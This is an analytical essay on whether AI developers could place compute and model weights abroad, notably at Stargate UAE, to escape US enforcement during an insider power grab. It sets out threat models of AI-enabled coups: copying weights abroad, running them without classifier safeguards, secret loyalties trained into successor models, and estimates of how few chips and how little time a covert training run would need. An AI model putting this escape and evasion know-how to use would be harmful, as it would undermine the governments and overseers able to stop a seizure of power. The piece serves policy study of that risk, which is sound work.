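# Moving AI Computing and Model Weights Abroad to Escape Home-State Enforcement

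## The argument from state force, and what moving abroad would change

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They train and run their models on specialised chips in large data centers, and the capacity of those chips is called "compute". Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. Most of the compute that American developers use is in the United States, but some is abroad, and governments in the Persian Gulf are bidding to host more.

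Some researchers fear that the leaders of an AI company could use its models to seize political power. A common reply is that the state has police and soldiers and can shut the company down. That depends on the company being within the state's reach, which a company might try to change by placing data centers and copies of its models in a friendly country. The home state is the country where the developer has its headquarters, its leaders and most of its assets. A host state is another country where it keeps data centers or model copies. In the most important current cases, the home state is the United States and the host state is the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

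### The argument in steps

Written out, the reply has four premises.

1. A frontier developer has no army and no police.
2. Its chips, its power supply and its leaders are all on the territory of one state.
3. That state can arrest the leaders, seize the chips and disconnect the power.
4. A state that discovers an attempt to seize power will use these means, and will use them in time.

If all four hold, a power grab by company insiders fails once the state detects it.

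Even Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research report that warns a small group could use AI to take over a country, says that a private army today "would be noticed and shut down" long before it could challenge a national military.

The most forceful statement of the state's side came out of a contract dispute in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, responded by announcing he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson started from a comparison by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is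 that powerful, Thompson argued, the United States cannot tolerate "an independent power structure" that seeks to escape its control. In his view, either the company accepts a subordinate place, or the government destroys it or removes Amodei. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economist Noah Smith reached the same conclusion. He reasoned that a state that loses its monopoly on force can no longer make laws or keep people safe, which is why an American may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun.

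Thompson and Smith were writing about a company that had turned down contract terms, which is far less serious than a conspiracy. They mostly argue about what a state would want to do (premise 4) and largely assume that it could do it. Still, the dispute shows that a state might need little physical force to act against a company. Hegseth's announcement would have barred all military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, and these include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, from which Anthropic rents its computing. Thompson thought the law allowed only a much narrower ban, covering work under government contracts. The newsletter Programmable Mutter added that courts might well resist, and that an administration has trouble disciplining AI companies it needs for its own plans. These limits matter in a contract dispute but would presumably matter less if someone openly tried to overthrow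 the government.

The argument also has weak points unrelated to geography. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its whole workforce and builds a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones to neutralise key officials, and premise 1 no longer holds. In another, a chief executive has AI systems train a secret loyalty into their successors, until systems with that loyalty are running military hardware. Forethought said that both scenarios require AI far beyond what existed in April 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk at Planned Obsolescence, suggested that police and armed forces may come to need AI to defend against AI. If one company's systems are far ahead of all others, the forces meant to restrain that company would then depend on it. In the argument's favour, *Extreme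 power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that those who hold power now will fight hard to keep it, provided they can tell what is going on.

Moving abroad affects premise 2, the claim that everything sits on one state's territory, and therefore the state's ability to seize and disconnect. It might give the company time, though not soldiers. Suppose that a model is helping its owners to design weapons or break into military networks, and that the police arrive at headquarters. If all the chips are in the same country, the work stops that day. If some are elsewhere and somebody is still willing to run them, the work can continue after detection, so it no longer follows that a detected attempt fails.

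### What a developer would have to move

A company that wanted to escape its home government's control would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it, according to *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It would also need electricity and a supply of new chips. Some of these are much easier to move abroad than others.

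The weights are the easiest to move because they are a file. Money also crosses borders electronically, but it passes through banks, and Redwood Research notes that essentially every major international bank wants to keep doing business in the United States. Employees can fly out, but hundreds or thousands of them leaving together would be front-page news, and their knowledge alone is probably not enough to compete with the companies that stayed.

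Individual chips are quite portable. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) observes that Nvidia's H100 and H200, two widely used AI chips, are small enough to smuggle. But smugglers often work in batches of a few thousand, and Redwood Research estimates that a frontier company would need to move millions. The chips would then need a site with enough power to run them. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* (March 2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht reported that Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online through a single 2.2-gigawatt campus, while the European Union's entire public stock of AI computing was roughly 57,000 accelerators (chips of this general kind). The company could not ship a power supply of that size, so it would have to find or build another, which takes years.

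A supply of new chips is the hardest thing for a company to keep when it moves abroad. The company buys its chips from manufacturers that rely on American equipment and software, and the American government can press those manufacturers to stop selling.

So a developer can easily move a finished model abroad, but very little of what it needs to make the next one. The large exception is chips that it installs abroad from the start, openly and with its government's permission, because these never have to be moved. A company that grows abroad for ten years could end up with much of what it could not have moved out of the country in a month, although it would still depend on the same manufacturers for replacements.

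### Three degrees of foreign presence

Talk of AI companies "going abroad" runs together at least three arrangements, and they do very different things to the state-force argument.

The mildest form of moving abroad is serving customers from data centers in other countries. A data center has to compute the answer to each question a user types, and Brookings explains that one near the user can do so with less delay. This is ordinary business, and companies already do it in many countries. But the model's weights have to be running in the data center that answers, so even this modest presence can put a working copy of the model abroad, along with the chips to run it.

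Training models abroad goes further. No customer is waiting for a response during training, so it can be done wherever electricity and permits are easiest to get. Brookings writes that the agreements President Trump announced with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in May 2025 could put some of America's most consequential strategic assets in a volatile region. Stargate UAE, a data-center campus in Abu Dhabi, is the best-known project of this kind. A developer that trains abroad places part of its ability to make new models under another government's laws, but its leaders, bank accounts and most of its staff are still at home, where the police can reach them.

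Moving the whole company abroad would also put its leaders out of the home state's reach. Leicht considered a move by Anthropic to Europe and dismissed it for the near future, because a developer depends on American compute and capital markets. Redwood Research thinks the US government would block the attempt. Leicht did favour a partial move, in which American developers would gradually build up a "sizeable minority" of their compute and business in allied democracies.

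The obstacles to a full departure do not rule out a power grab. A company that wants to compete for years needs everything listed in the last section, including new chips. Conspirators need only one sufficiently capable model, enough chips to run it, and a few weeks or months in which nobody switches the chips off. The number of chips and weeks would depend on what the model can do, which nobody knows in advance. But training models abroad, or even just serving customers there, might be enough for them.

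### Why a company would build abroad

Most of the reasons for moving AI computing abroad are practical. Large data centers need gigawatts of electricity, and in parts of the United States a grid connection takes years. Local opposition is growing, and some American counties already have moratoriums on new construction. Other governments offer abundant energy, quick permits and subsidies, and the Gulf states also offer investment from their sovereign wealth funds. Brookings describes all of these reasons in terms of cost and speed.

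A second motive is to get away from regulation. Redwood Research lists restrictive federal rules, including rules meant to prevent catastrophes, among the reasons a company might want to leave, and notes that AI companies have fought proposed regulation before by threatening to relocate. A third is fear of the home government. Days after Hegseth's announcement, Leicht argued to developers that any government could turn off a data center on its soil, so a company should not keep everything under the government that had just threatened it. People who care about the rule of law could find that persuasive. 80,000 Hours lists data centers in democracies outside the United States among the possible safeguards against power becoming too concentrated.

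The fourth motive would be to prepare a power grab. No company is known to have built abroad for this reason. Brookings, Redwood Research and Leicht all discuss why developers build abroad or might want to leave, and none gives an example. This is only weak evidence that no such case exists, since none of the three looked for one and a company planning a power grab would give another reason, such as cheap electricity. Still, the known projects make sense without this motive.

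A company's original motive for building abroad may not matter much to the state-force argument. A data center it built in Abu Dhabi in 2026 for cheap power would still be there in 2030, when the company may have different leaders, or the same leaders with a much stronger model.

### Who may make the rules, and who may enforce them

International law distinguishes a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them by taking away someone's liberty or property. Oxman (2007) explains in the encyclopedia article *Jurisdiction of States* that the two powers have different limits. A state can often make rules for conduct in other countries, but it generally may not make arrests or seizures on another state's territory without that state's consent.

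A state's right to make rules rests mainly on two principles. The territorial principle gives it jurisdiction over the people, property and activities within its borders. The nationality principle gives it jurisdiction over its nationals, including companies, wherever they are.

If an American developer runs a data center in Abu Dhabi, the UAE has territorial jurisdiction over the building and everyone in it, including Americans. It can decide what may run there, and it can send in the police. The United States has jurisdiction over the company by nationality, so it can order the company to stop a training run there. If the company refuses, American courts can fine it, and American officers can seize its property in California and arrest its chief executive in San Francisco. But those officers may not enter the data center and switch off the chips without the UAE's consent.

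Registering in another country would not free the company from American rules. Many states determine a company's nationality by its place of incorporation and others by its seat, but for some purposes a state may consider who controls the company. A subsidiary registered in the UAE might therefore still be subject to American claims. Oxman also describes jurisdiction over acts abroad that cause harm at home, and over foreigners abroad who attack a state's governmental functions. A plot to overthrow the American government would give the United States a good claim to jurisdiction on either ground, whatever the plotters' nationality.

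But a state can claim jurisdiction over a facility without controlling it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a study of data centers outside the United States, stress that several governments may have jurisdiction over the same facility at once. Which of them controls it depends on their power to enforce, the company's cooperation and the agreements between the states. In the Abu Dhabi case, an American order works smoothly as long as the company obeys, but the state-force argument concerns a company that has stopped obeying.

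Thompson would say that this overstates the law's force, because he thinks international law binds only where somebody can enforce it. Recent events partly support him. American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, then the president of Venezuela, in a raid on his own country. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East, so being far away in another country does not make such buildings hard to hit. Premise 3 therefore still holds for chips in Abu Dhabi, but in an altered form: the home state can disconnect them if the host agrees, or if the home state is prepared to act against the host's will. Acting against the will of the UAE, a partner in which American companies have invested heavily, would be a far more serious decision than sending federal marshals to a building in Virginia.

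## How much frontier computing capacity is abroad, and who controls it

The more chips a developer has abroad, the less a raid on its American data centers achieves. So far the foreign share is fairly small. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, and Stargate UAE was still under construction in November 2026. But if the partners finish it as announced, it will have more computing capacity than OpenAI used worldwide at the end of 2025.

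### Where the chips are

Data centers contain many kinds of AI chip, so researchers measure their combined capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates computing capacity from satellite images, customs records and company disclosures, puts the world total in operation at the end of 2025 at about 16 million in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a statistical survey of the field, gives 17.1 million and finds that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

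Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The remaining share, about 18%, is in all other countries combined, and equals nearly 3 million H100-equivalents if the same shares hold for the chips now in operation.

No single frontier developer had that much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million, all with wide margins of error. But the 3 million are spread across many countries and owners, and most are presumably in use for other work, so a developer could not gather them at short notice.

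A chip's location also does not determine who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can use many of these machines remotely through cloud services. A developer in California can rent chips in Norway, and a company in Riyadh can rent chips in Texas. Ownership is more concentrated than location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, so some of the chips abroad belong to companies that the American government can give orders to.

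### What exists in the Gulf

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, with the first 200 megawatts due to start in 2026. OpenAI's partners are the Emirati AI company G42, the American companies Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, and Japan's SoftBank. The cluster is the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, which would be the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

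The date for Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts has slipped a little. In December 2025, the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, promised them for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By June 2026, the expected date was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In September, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), said the first phase was still on course for 2026 but the UAE was likely to spread the rest of the campus over several sites.

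No public evidence shows that the first phase was running by early December 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in its directory of data centers, listed the site on 18 November as under construction with no computing capacity yet, and forecast that the first two buildings would start operating on 1 December. That forecast is less certain than its exact date suggests, because the latest satellite image Epoch AI had was a year old and showed two partly built halls. Epoch AI estimated the rest of the schedule from a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which was more than a year late.

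Saudi Arabia's main project is at an earlier stage. Humain, a company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 gigawatts of data center capacity and says it is on schedule, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). It was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE's single gigawatt will cost about $38 billion. At that price, 6 gigawatts would cost about $230 billion, so Humain's first round would cover about 1% of the plan, though it may well raise more later.

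The table sets these projects beside two American yardsticks: OpenAI's existing computing, and a site described in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

| Project | Status in late 2026 | Power | H100-equivalents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | Under construction | 200 MW | 253,000 | Epoch AI |
| Stargate UAE, complete | Projected for January 2028 | 1 GW | 2.02 million | Epoch AI |
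| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | Announced | 4 GW | No estimate | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Planned | Over 6 GW | No estimate | Al-Eqtisadiah |
| Stargate New Mexico | Under construction, projected for late 2028 | No figure | 5.1 million | Epoch AI |
| All computing used by OpenAI, end of 2025 | Operating | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | Epoch AI |

American companies already run general cloud data centers in the Gulf, including Amazon's in the UAE and Bahrain, but none of the large AI projects in the table is known to be operating.

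The American sites are growing too. The New Mexico site alone would have two and a half times the capacity of the finished Stargate UAE. If world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would reach about 175 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028. Stargate UAE would be a little over 1% of that, though still very large for one developer.

China has large sites too, though an American developer could hardly use them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The European Union's public AI computers, which have roughly 57,000 accelerators according to Leicht, have far less capacity than even the first phase in Abu Dhabi.

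The projection for 2028 also depends on American permission. Epoch AI notes that reported export agreements suggest G42, Oracle or both can buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Two or three years at that rate would bring 200,000 to 300,000 chips, and each would have to do the work of seven to ten H100s to reach the projected total. Nvidia's coming chips may be that powerful. If they are not, the buildings will be ready before there are enough chips to fill them.

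### Who controls Stargate UAE

Several companies and two governments share control of the site. G42 is building it through its subsidiary Khazna Data Centres. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to The Straits Times. The UAE government would presumably not need a court order to get G42's cooperation.

It is less clear who will own the chips. Epoch AI lists G42 as the likely owner, but Oracle may own some of them. OpenAI and Oracle will run the cluster, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*. OpenAI will be the main user. The agreement between the two governments allows only the big American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers to use the campus's computing.

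| Layer | Who holds it | What the UAE can do | What the United States can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | A site in the emirate of Abu Dhabi | Send police, block access, cut the power | Nothing on the spot without the UAE's consent, short of force |
| Building | G42, through Khazna | Give the owner orders, enter, close it | Put pressure on G42 through its American partners |
| Chips | Probably G42, perhaps partly Oracle | Seize them or guard them | Attach conditions to exports, stop new deliveries, give orders to Oracle |
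| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle | Give orders to the staff on site or expel them | Give orders to both companies and punish them at home |
| User | OpenAI, with Emirati customers | Cut off its access | Give orders to OpenAI and arrest its leaders at home |

The UAE could shut down the whole site by itself. Unless it used force, the United States would have to act through the companies or through its controls on chip exports, which include a July 2026 rule on exports to the UAE. US troops are stationed close to the site at Al Dhafra Air Base, but a foreign base normally depends on the host's agreement.

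If OpenAI's leaders ignored an American order to stop, the government could turn to Oracle, which has a large business at home and little reason to risk it for a customer's conspiracy. The order would work if Oracle's staff could shut the cluster down and nobody in Abu Dhabi prevented them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others, according to Epoch AI, so the government would usually have another American company to turn to. This safeguard is weaker for Google and Meta, which own enormous numbers of chips themselves.

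But G42 could then restart its own chips in its own building. It would need a copy of the model's weights and engineers able to run such a cluster, and OpenAI's leaders could supply both. The site could then keep running in defiance of American orders for as long as the UAE allowed it, so a developer planning this would need the host country's active help. If Oracle owned the chips, the American government could order it to disable them before leaving, and G42 would have much less to restart.

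OpenAI's announcement of the project also included Emirati investment in Stargate data centers in the United States, where the American government has jurisdiction over it. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 on energy, investment and public services. According to Lee, funds from the region were also reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, which would add to Gulf investment in the company.

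### Who operates data centers outside the United States

Few foreign data centers have as many partners as Stargate UAE, so it is a poor guide to the rest. Richardson and colleagues catalogued 775 projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries, then checked the results by hand and recorded who funded, supplied and operated each project. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there. Because chip counts are not public for most projects, the researchers used the money invested as a rough measure of computing capacity.

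American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the investment, so they tend to run the larger ones. They operated 27% of the projects with a reported AI use and 56% of the investment in those projects. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects and 5% of the investment, though public information on Chinese projects is scarce and the real share is probably higher. Counting any role, including funding and supplying hardware, American companies took part in 93% of the AI investment.

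The researchers then estimated how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could claim authority over. They started with a figure from Synergy Research Group, a market research company, that 54% of capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives 76%. The 54% covers large data centers of every kind, and AI chips are more concentrated in the United States. Starting from Epoch AI's 72% instead, the same calculation gives about 85%, or 81% assuming the United States can claim authority over none of the capacity in China.

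These results are rough. The operator is unknown for 53% of the projects, which account for 36% of the investment. If all the unknown operators were American, the American share of investment would be 84% instead of 48%. The results also count planned projects alongside finished ones, even though 12% of the projects had reported setbacks such as delays and cancellations. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements of May 2025. The search question may also be biased, because its focus on "sovereign compute projects" and partnerships with large companies would tend to turn up government deals with well-known cloud companies and miss ordinary local data centers.

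The state-force argument faces a further difficulty because the 48% includes sites where an American order could reach the operator but someone else holds the equipment. Stargate UAE, for example, would count as American-operated under the study's definition because Oracle and OpenAI are to run it, yet G42 has the building and probably the chips. A developer that wanted to avoid American operators altogether could look to countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, where the study found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

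### How long a training run would take

Developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of additions and multiplications it takes. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than about 10^26 of these operations. That figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to an Anthropic employee cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

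An H100-equivalent can do about 2×10^15 simple operations a second at its peak, by the figures in Epoch AI's directory. In training it achieves much less, because it does many of the calculations with more precise numbers, which take longer, and because chips have to wait for data from one another. A reasonable assumption is 4×10^14 useful operations a second, a fifth of the peak. For 100,000 H100-equivalents the calculation is then:

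- 100,000 × 4×10^14 = 4×10^19 operations a second
- 10^26 ÷ 4×10^19 = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The first phase of Stargate UAE, with 253,000 H100-equivalents, would need 11 days, and the full site would need about a day and a half. The second figure is a measure of capacity more than a realistic schedule, because training steps depend on one another and two million chips would be hard to keep busy on a single model.

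A developer with enough time could also use a much smaller site. With 20,000 H100-equivalents, the run would take about five months. At the first phase's ratio of chips to power, those chips would need a data center of roughly 16 megawatts, less than a tenth of the first phase. backslashN warned that international agreements that rely on watching the largest clusters work badly if smaller ones can train dangerous models. A home state that watched only the best-known campuses abroad would have the same problem.

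A reply to backslashN points out that Kaplan's statement covers "most" of the year's models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10^26 operations. Stargate UAE would be large enough to train a frontier model even if a run took 10^27 operations, which would take the first phase almost four months and the complete site two weeks.

### Why a company needs more than one training run

With the computing capacity it had at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have completed a training run of 10^26 operations in about 40 hours, or about 220 such runs in a year. It releases only a handful of major models a year, so it must use nearly all of its chips for other work, unless its training runs are far larger than Anthropic's.

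Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers and the other half for research and development. In 2024, the latest year for which Epoch AI breaks down research compute, most of it went to experiments rather than final training runs. Developers test data, settings and training methods on many models that they never release, because they cannot tell in advance which will work. The 29-day result holds only if somebody has already done these experiments and found a method that works.

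Conspirators could do without some of this. They could stop serving customers and use all the chips themselves. If they already had a training recipe, they could use it to train one more model. After that, their progress would slow or stop unless they kept enough chips and researchers for new experiments. Rival developers would meanwhile continue their own experiments.

Losing the customers would also cut off the developer's revenue. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, mostly on hardware that belongs to others. A cloud company could stop serving a developer that no longer paid. But G42 probably owns the chips in Abu Dhabi, and it could let the developer use them for free.

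## What a copy of the model weights abroad would be worth

A developer that lost its American data centers would still have its model if a copy of the weights existed in another country. Making that copy is quick. A model of a trillion numbers, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, small enough for a single hard drive. A connection of 10 gigabits a second, modest for a data center, could send it to Abu Dhabi in about 27 minutes. By contrast, the Stargate UAE data center campus is projected to be completed in January 2028, more than two and a half years after it was announced.

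The home state can use satellites to watch a gigawatt data center being built for years before the first chip runs. It may learn that model weights have been copied only afterwards, if at all, because copying leaves the original in place.

The weights are useless without chips, but running one copy does not take many. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 25 of them could hold a two-terabyte model, and four ordinary servers with eight chips each would leave some memory for the work in progress. That would give a small group a very capable assistant. The first phase of Stargate UAE, with 253,000 H100-equivalents, could run nearly 8,000 such copies at once, each working on many tasks, which would give the group something closer to a large workforce.

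### Where the copies are now

Andrew Reddie, who studies technology and security at Berkeley, thinks the weights of the leading American models stay in the United States. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), he writes that OpenAI and Anthropic typically host their models on American servers and that users abroad get only access to them.

That is probably too sweeping. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND said that ChatGPT needs local deployment to reduce delay and meet rules on where data may go, and that this is a common reason for cloud companies to expand worldwide. The American government also expected copies abroad. Its January 2025 rule on weights set security conditions for storing them in riskier countries, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce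 Issues Interim Final Rule*. Those conditions would have had little purpose if every copy stayed in the United States. Reddie may still be right about most copies, or about the newest models.

Anthropic sells its best public model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and Google's cloud offers one version that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages. All three cloud companies have data centers on several continents. That doesn't show which data centers hold the weights, since a customer in Frankfurt can send questions to a model in Virginia. But a developer that wanted a copy in a particular country would often already have a business partner there.

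Data centers normally encrypt files as valuable as model weights, so a stolen disk is useless without the key. While the model is running, the weights' security also depends on who can log in to the machines or enter the building. Some newer chips have hardware that encrypts their memory so that even the operator can't read it.

These measures mainly protect against thieves and a host that tries to look at the weights. They do much less against the developer's own leaders, who decide who gets the keys. Those leaders might still need help from several engineers, and an engineer who refuses or calls the police may be a better safeguard than encryption. A cloud company that controls the machines could also refuse, as Oracle could at Stargate UAE.

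### What the holder of a copy has, and what is missing

The holder of a copy has a working model, possibly with fewer restrictions than the public version. What users can do with a model can depend heavily on safeguards outside the weights. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's two most powerful models of June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and made Mythos 5, which had fewer, available to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts.

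Some of Fable 5's safeguards come from its training, and others are separate from the model. Smaller AI systems called classifiers block dangerous requests, and Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. Anyone running a copy on their own machines can leave out the classifiers, and Anthropic doesn't see their requests, so a copy in the hands of conspirators would be closer to Mythos 5 than to Fable 5.

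The holder can also train the model further, to make it better at one kind of work or more loyal to its new owners, with far less computing than starting from nothing. Heim compared stealing weights to stealing chips, because the thief no longer needs the computing that went into the model. In January 2025 Heim put the computing for a run of 10^26 operations at more than $100 million. But the first phase of Stargate UAE could do a run of that size in about 11 days, so the saved computing is not the main attraction for anyone with such a site. The weights also contain the results of all the experiments the developer did to find a method that works, so the holder benefits from the method without having to know it.

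To make the next model, the holder would need the research code, the training data, the records of what failed, and people who understand them. An outside thief who took only the weights would have none of these. The developer's leaders could copy the code and data abroad too, but moving the researchers would be much harder.

### How quickly a copy falls behind

A copied model keeps its capabilities but falls behind as competing models improve. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and had released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 by early December, so a copy made on release day would have been two versions behind in less than six months.

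Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also limit how long a copy would keep its value. The best of them are some months behind the best closed models. Once they catch up with the copied model, any government, company or criminal with enough chips could run something as capable. As a rough guess, a copy would probably fall behind the frontier within half a year and lose most of its advantage over open-weight models within about a year.

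On some tasks, a stronger model has no advantage over weaker ones. When Anthropic examined the software flaws behind the government's June 2026 order against Fable 5, it found that much weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and it described the flaws as minor, so the test provides little evidence about the difficult attacks at which Mythos 5 was strongest.

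The ageing of the copied model matters less to conspirators than to a company competing for customers, because conspirators need an advantage only over the people trying to stop them, and only for a while. But those people include a government that can use every other developer's newest models. The conspirators' position would weaken each month after they made the copy, which gives them a reason to act fast and the home state a reason to delay them.

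Delay helps the home state more against some threats than others. Defenders with a newer model can find and repair the software flaws that an older one would exploit. But if the older model has already helped its owners design a working weapon, better models elsewhere do not undo the design.

### Whether the model could rebuild what was left behind

The discussion so far assumes that a copy of the weights comes without researchers. A model that can do AI research might replace them by writing the missing code, producing training data, planning experiments and keeping the cluster running. The copy might then improve instead of falling behind. Developers already use their models for a good deal of this work, so this possibility is a serious reason to doubt any estimate of how long a copy stays useful.

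The model could not supply chips, however, and research uses a lot of them. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and development at the end of 2025, half of its total. The first phase of Stargate UAE would have 29% as many as OpenAI had for research and development. The conspirators would have to divide these chips between running the model as a researcher and testing its ideas. Rival developers would have AI researchers at least as good and several times as many chips, so the conspirators' copy could fall further behind even if it kept improving.

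The complete site, with about 2 million H100-equivalents, would be a much better base, though rivals will also have grown by 2028. If AI researchers learned to get far more out of each experiment, a small site with an excellent model could do better than its share of the world's chips suggests.

### The control on weights that never took effect

The United States has tried once to control the export of weights in general. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mostly concerned chips, but it also put weights on the list of controlled items for the first time, under the number 4E091. According to Faegre Drinker, the entry covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Developers who met security conditions could export weights to low-risk countries and approved users without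 a licence. Heim noted that the rule did not cover weights that were already public.

Companies had until May 15, 120 days after publication, to comply (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). On May 13 the Trump administration announced it was dropping the rule, so no developer ever had to apply for a licence under it. The entry for weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. A new rule formally removed it on November 19, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

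The old threshold would not work well today, since most Claude models released in 2026 would have been at or below it.

Since November, the control list has had no entry for model weights. The government can still send a particular company a letter requiring it to get a licence, and it did so in June 2026.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before it could give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. This was an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without a public rulemaking. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of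 chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but has never issued one this broad.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws.

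Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

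Anthropic made concessions to get its models back online. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and promised the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

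Lawyers doubted that the government had the authority for this order, mainly because most users of Fable 5 send questions over the internet and get answers without ever receiving the weights. The weights themselves are an easier legal case. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called them the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the actual technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had long held that foreigners' use of software on an American server was not an export, provided they received no code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three of the bureau's opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The law firm also found the letter's legal basis odd, because one of the two provisions cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order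 applied to foreigners everywhere.

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States under the "deemed export" doctrine, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a big stretch to say that answering a prompt "releases" the model, since the bureau said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

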